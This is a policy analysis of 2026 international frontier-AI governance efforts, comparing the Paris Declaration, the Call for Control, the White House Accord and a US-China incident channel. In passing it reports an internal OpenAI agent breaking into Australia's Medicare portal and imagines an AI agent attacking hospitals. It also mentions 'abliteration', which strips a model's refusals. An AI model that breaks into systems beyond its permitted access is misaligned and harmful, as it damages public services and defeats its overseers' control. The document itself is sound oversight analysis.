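- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

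Others can still join the declaration. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are among those that have not signed. Only four of the Network's ten members signed, although the declaration gives the Network a role in making test methods and results easier to compare. Germany, South Korea and Singapore did not sign, nor did the EU as a body.

#### What the signatories promised

The main promise is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Governments, researchers and developers are to build it from existing frameworks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. It will focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over a model.

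The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. It could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results.

Developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. They also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters because the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal.

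The developers who signed the declaration acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of editing an open model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They want to address this without losing the benefits of open weights for research, but they don't explain how.

All three groups committed to sharing information and warning each other early. They see value in classifying incidents the same way and in reporting signs of serious harm before it happens, but promise only to explore whether this needs a new mechanism. Governments will also offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, and they recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

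#### What the promises are worth

The declaration is unenforceable because it sets no penalties or deadlines and gives no organisation the job of checking compliance. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or sanctions either. A developer that turned away an evaluator could argue that testing wasn't "appropriate", and nobody would have the authority to overrule it.

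The declaration is better at leaving room for national differences. Its signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so each country keeps its own rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. This is close to a common method that lets countries diverge. But the promise means little in a country whose authorities have set no standards. Britain, for example, has no law on frontier models.

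The repository could be the most useful part, especially for a country like Sierra Leone, which could read comparable results without paying for tests. It should hold report forms, general methods, results and retired test questions, but working attacks should stay with the institutes. It is also the easiest promise to check, since anyone will be able to see whether it exists and what is in it.

The declaration adds little legal protection for EU governments, because the AI Act already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and report serious incidents. Canada, Japan and Bahrain have no such law, so even a non-binding promise from OpenAI or Anthropic gives them something to cite when they ask for information.

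### The Call for Control

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement with much stronger demands (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The 22 original signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

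They call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

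The statement is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off in treaties between breadth (many members) and depth (strict rules). The Call could combine more than twice as many countries as the Paris Declaration with stronger demands because hardly any of its signatories would have to carry out the testing. No company signed it, and neither did the two countries where most frontier developers are based. Companies did take part in Paris, where the wording changed from "mandatory" to "where appropriate".

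The two texts could still support each other. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. The fifteen countries that signed only the Call could ask to join the Paris work on evaluation, which would give it wider support without a new treaty. The proposed UN institution would also need that work, because it couldn't bring states together when a model crossed a threshold unless they had already agreed on how to measure the model's abilities.

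### Britain's global standards and Trump's refusal

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to go further than a shared method. In New York in September 2026, he told business leaders that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards", with AISI in a leading role, according to Business Standard. He sees Britain as an honest broker between other countries and plans to make AI a priority when it leads the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

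CEPA supports a central role for AISI because both Washington and Brussels respect it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. But AISI can't impose decisions on anyone, and Bradley doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards. OpenAI's Sam Altman has instead called for an American-led forum, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports a US standards body.

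President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", in line with earlier American policy. At a separate summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement on AI that China supported, and Vice President Vance warned against "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025). Britain has since moved towards the signatories, but the United States has not.

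The United States has good arguments against a single binding global rule. American companies would bear most of the cost, most of the governments voting on it would have no comparable companies, and a slow international body might lock in a bad test. These arguments are much weaker against a common test method, which would leave Washington free to act on the results as it liked. Burnham's phrase "principles and standards" could mean either a rule or a method, so he might get further with Washington if he said plainly that he meant the method.

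#### The White House Accord

Trump's alternative is self-regulation. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and in use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
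- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four steps into law later.

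| | Call for Control | White House Accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2026) | 21 September | 29 September | 9 November |
| Signatories | 22 political leaders | Trump and six companies | Nine governments and nine companies |
| Outside checks | Mandatory tests before deployment | An auditor checks the company's controls | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Shared reporting | No reporting between countries | Early warning and common categories |
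| New international body | Explore one at the UN | None | Explore whether a mechanism would help |
| Binding | No | No | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI signed both Trump's accord and the international Paris Declaration. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed only the accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but the company signed the Paris Declaration.

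This overlap could give other governments useful evidence without any new American rule. If Anthropic and OpenAI have to hire outside auditors, the companies could ask those auditors to report in the format that the Paris signatories develop, and put the non-sensitive parts in the repository. The evidence would be limited, because an auditor who finds good controls hasn't measured what the model can do. The administration might also object to American audit reports going abroad, as it did to early British testing.

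### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a narrower membership in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Ryan's (2026) summary in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Amodei wants democracies to coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and keep those chips from adversaries. Worldwide participation would come later. Domestically, he would require third-party tests of powerful models and let the government block those with unacceptable risks.

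The best argument for a coalition of friendly countries is that governments that trust each other can share secret test results in full, such as transcripts that show how to get past a model's safeguards. A mixed group may get only a summary. Fort also expects a small group of friendly countries to write and revise standards faster than a large one.

Ryan argues that the coalition would fail on verification and legitimacy. Members need to see what is happening where the risks are, including in countries they don't trust. The states that would have to follow the rules also need to have helped write them. A pathogen made with a model's help would spread regardless of who belonged to the coalition. Ryan adds that developing countries, which appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, are among the most exposed because many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that can't handle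 a surge of patients.

The nuclear precedent partly supports Ryan, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections cover rivals as well as friends. But he acknowledges that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, ending about a decade of negotiation. Ryan concludes that work on verification should begin early. That is sensible, but friendly countries shouldn't wait a decade for verification before sharing test results.

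The share of notable AI models a coalition covers depends mostly on whether the United States joins. Based on figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a coalition of every country except China would have covered about 76% of the notable models from 2024, while one that also lacked the United States would have covered about 11%. The Paris signatories cover more than these figures suggest, because three large American companies signed independently.

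Leaving China out matters less for some tasks than for others. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, any institute can download and test the model. But outsiders can't test it or get its weaknesses fixed before release, and they can't learn about an accident inside a Chinese laboratory.

Being a democracy is also a poor membership criterion for a testing group. It would probably exclude the United Arab Emirates, which has a developer that signed the Seoul commitments, and Bahrain, which signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration. It would admit democracies that have no secure place to keep a dangerous transcript. A group that shares sensitive results should ask whether a country has competent testers, can keep secrets, and has promised not to use the results for attacks. Some non-democracies might meet these criteria, but China and the United States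 would be unlikely to trust each other's promises.

### The channel between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The two countries planned the next exchange for November.

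InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the US-China communication channel for AI incidents and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would send.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the United States and China to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. He points out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents, then agree with the other on when to share those reports. The United States has no federal reporting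 law, though California and New York have their own.

The dialogue may also cover testing. In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He said this the same week he took part in the Paris meeting. His government is evidently willing to discuss test methods even with its main rival, so it seems to object more to rules made by others than to cooperation itself.

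The channel probably won't carry much more than warnings. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit may already have achieved about as much as the relationship allows. But a warning can be valuable without containing secrets. For example, "An agent from our servers is attacking your hospitals; block these addresses" reveals nothing about how either country tests its models. So Fort still seems right to choose incident response as the task for a group that includes China.

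However, a bilateral channel doesn't protect anyone else. If the agent were attacking hospitals in Indonesia, neither government would have to warn the Indonesian government. Other countries should ask both governments to send the same short notices to any affected country's contact point.

### What states without frontier developers can offer or withhold

Countries without a frontier developer, which are the majority, have an especially strong reason to share a testing procedure. Their leverage is access to their markets, and they have more of it as a group. Suppose that entering one country's market is worth 2 to a developer and that opening its model to outside testers costs 5. A single country that demands testing will lose the developer. If three countries accept the same test, their markets are worth 6 together and the test still costs 5, so the developer should agree. If each of the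 three insisted on its own test, the cost would be 15 and the developer would leave all of them.

Carrying out the threat would hurt local users too, and it can't overcome a ban by the developer's own government. Governments could start with a milder condition, such as buying AI for public services only from developers that publish independent test results in the common format. A developer that refused would lose public contracts but could still sell to other customers.

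A few countries have leverage over hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many of the steps in making advanced AI chips can each be carried out by only one to three companies, whereas the goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield proposes an international agency that would grow out of the Network and certify national regulation. Only countries with certified regulation would receive advanced chips.

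The Netherlands has real influence over such a scheme because its company ASML makes the machines used for the most advanced chips. But Belfield's plan also relies on American export controls, so it would mainly put pressure on countries that need to import chips. Most countries without developers might have to meet the scheme's conditions but couldn't use it to influence others. Kenya, for example, would gain no leverage over the United States.

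Skilled testers give a country a more cooperative kind of leverage. OpenAI had good reason to value British testing after AISI found the weaknesses in GPT-5. A smaller country can offer something similar if it has red-teamers who work in languages the developer's staff don't speak.

Governments can also investigate harm on their own territory. Australia has no frontier developer, but after the Medicare breach its parliament publicly questioned OpenAI and got an apology. Such pressure comes only after the damage, and a company will probably take it more seriously from a rich market than a poor one. Poorer states could gain influence by jointly investigating a model that has harmed people in several of them.

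### Whether a small group should move first

A small group can make it worthwhile for others to join. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country needs a benefit of more than 6 to justify joining, and that each existing member's results are worth 1 to it. No country would join an arrangement with no members. But if seven countries start together, an eighth would gain 7, so it joins, and the next country has even more reason to.

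The founders can also discourage other countries from joining by writing the rules to suit themselves. Following those rules might cost the eighth country 9 instead of 6, so it would lose 2 by joining and stay out. A small start therefore helps only if outsiders can meet the terms at a reasonable cost.

There are some encouraging precedents for starting with a small group. The arrangement on IT security certificates has grown well beyond its five founders, and the OECD's chemicals system has admitted non-OECD countries. Cihon and colleagues cite a claim that a smaller climate partnership led by the United States helped the wider effort by winning voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol didn't bind. These examples probably make starting small look more successful than it is, since people are more likely to remember the small groups that grew.

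Waiting for every country to join risks weakening the agreement. Cihon and colleagues argue that negotiators considerably weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later left anyway. If the countries that signed the Paris declaration on AI now softened its text to persuade the United States to sign, they could weaken the declaration and still not get an American signature. They would do better to develop the evaluation framework themselves and let American institutes use it without signing anything.

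The terms for later members matter more than the size of the first group. New members should be able to join the work on methods straight away, observe other countries' tests while they train their own staff, and see sensitive results once they have shown they can protect them. Neither their licensing and usage rules nor their membership of another forum should affect whether they can join. They also need a vote on revisions. A country that joins in the third year should be able to propose a new threat model or a test in its own language on the same terms as France or Britain.
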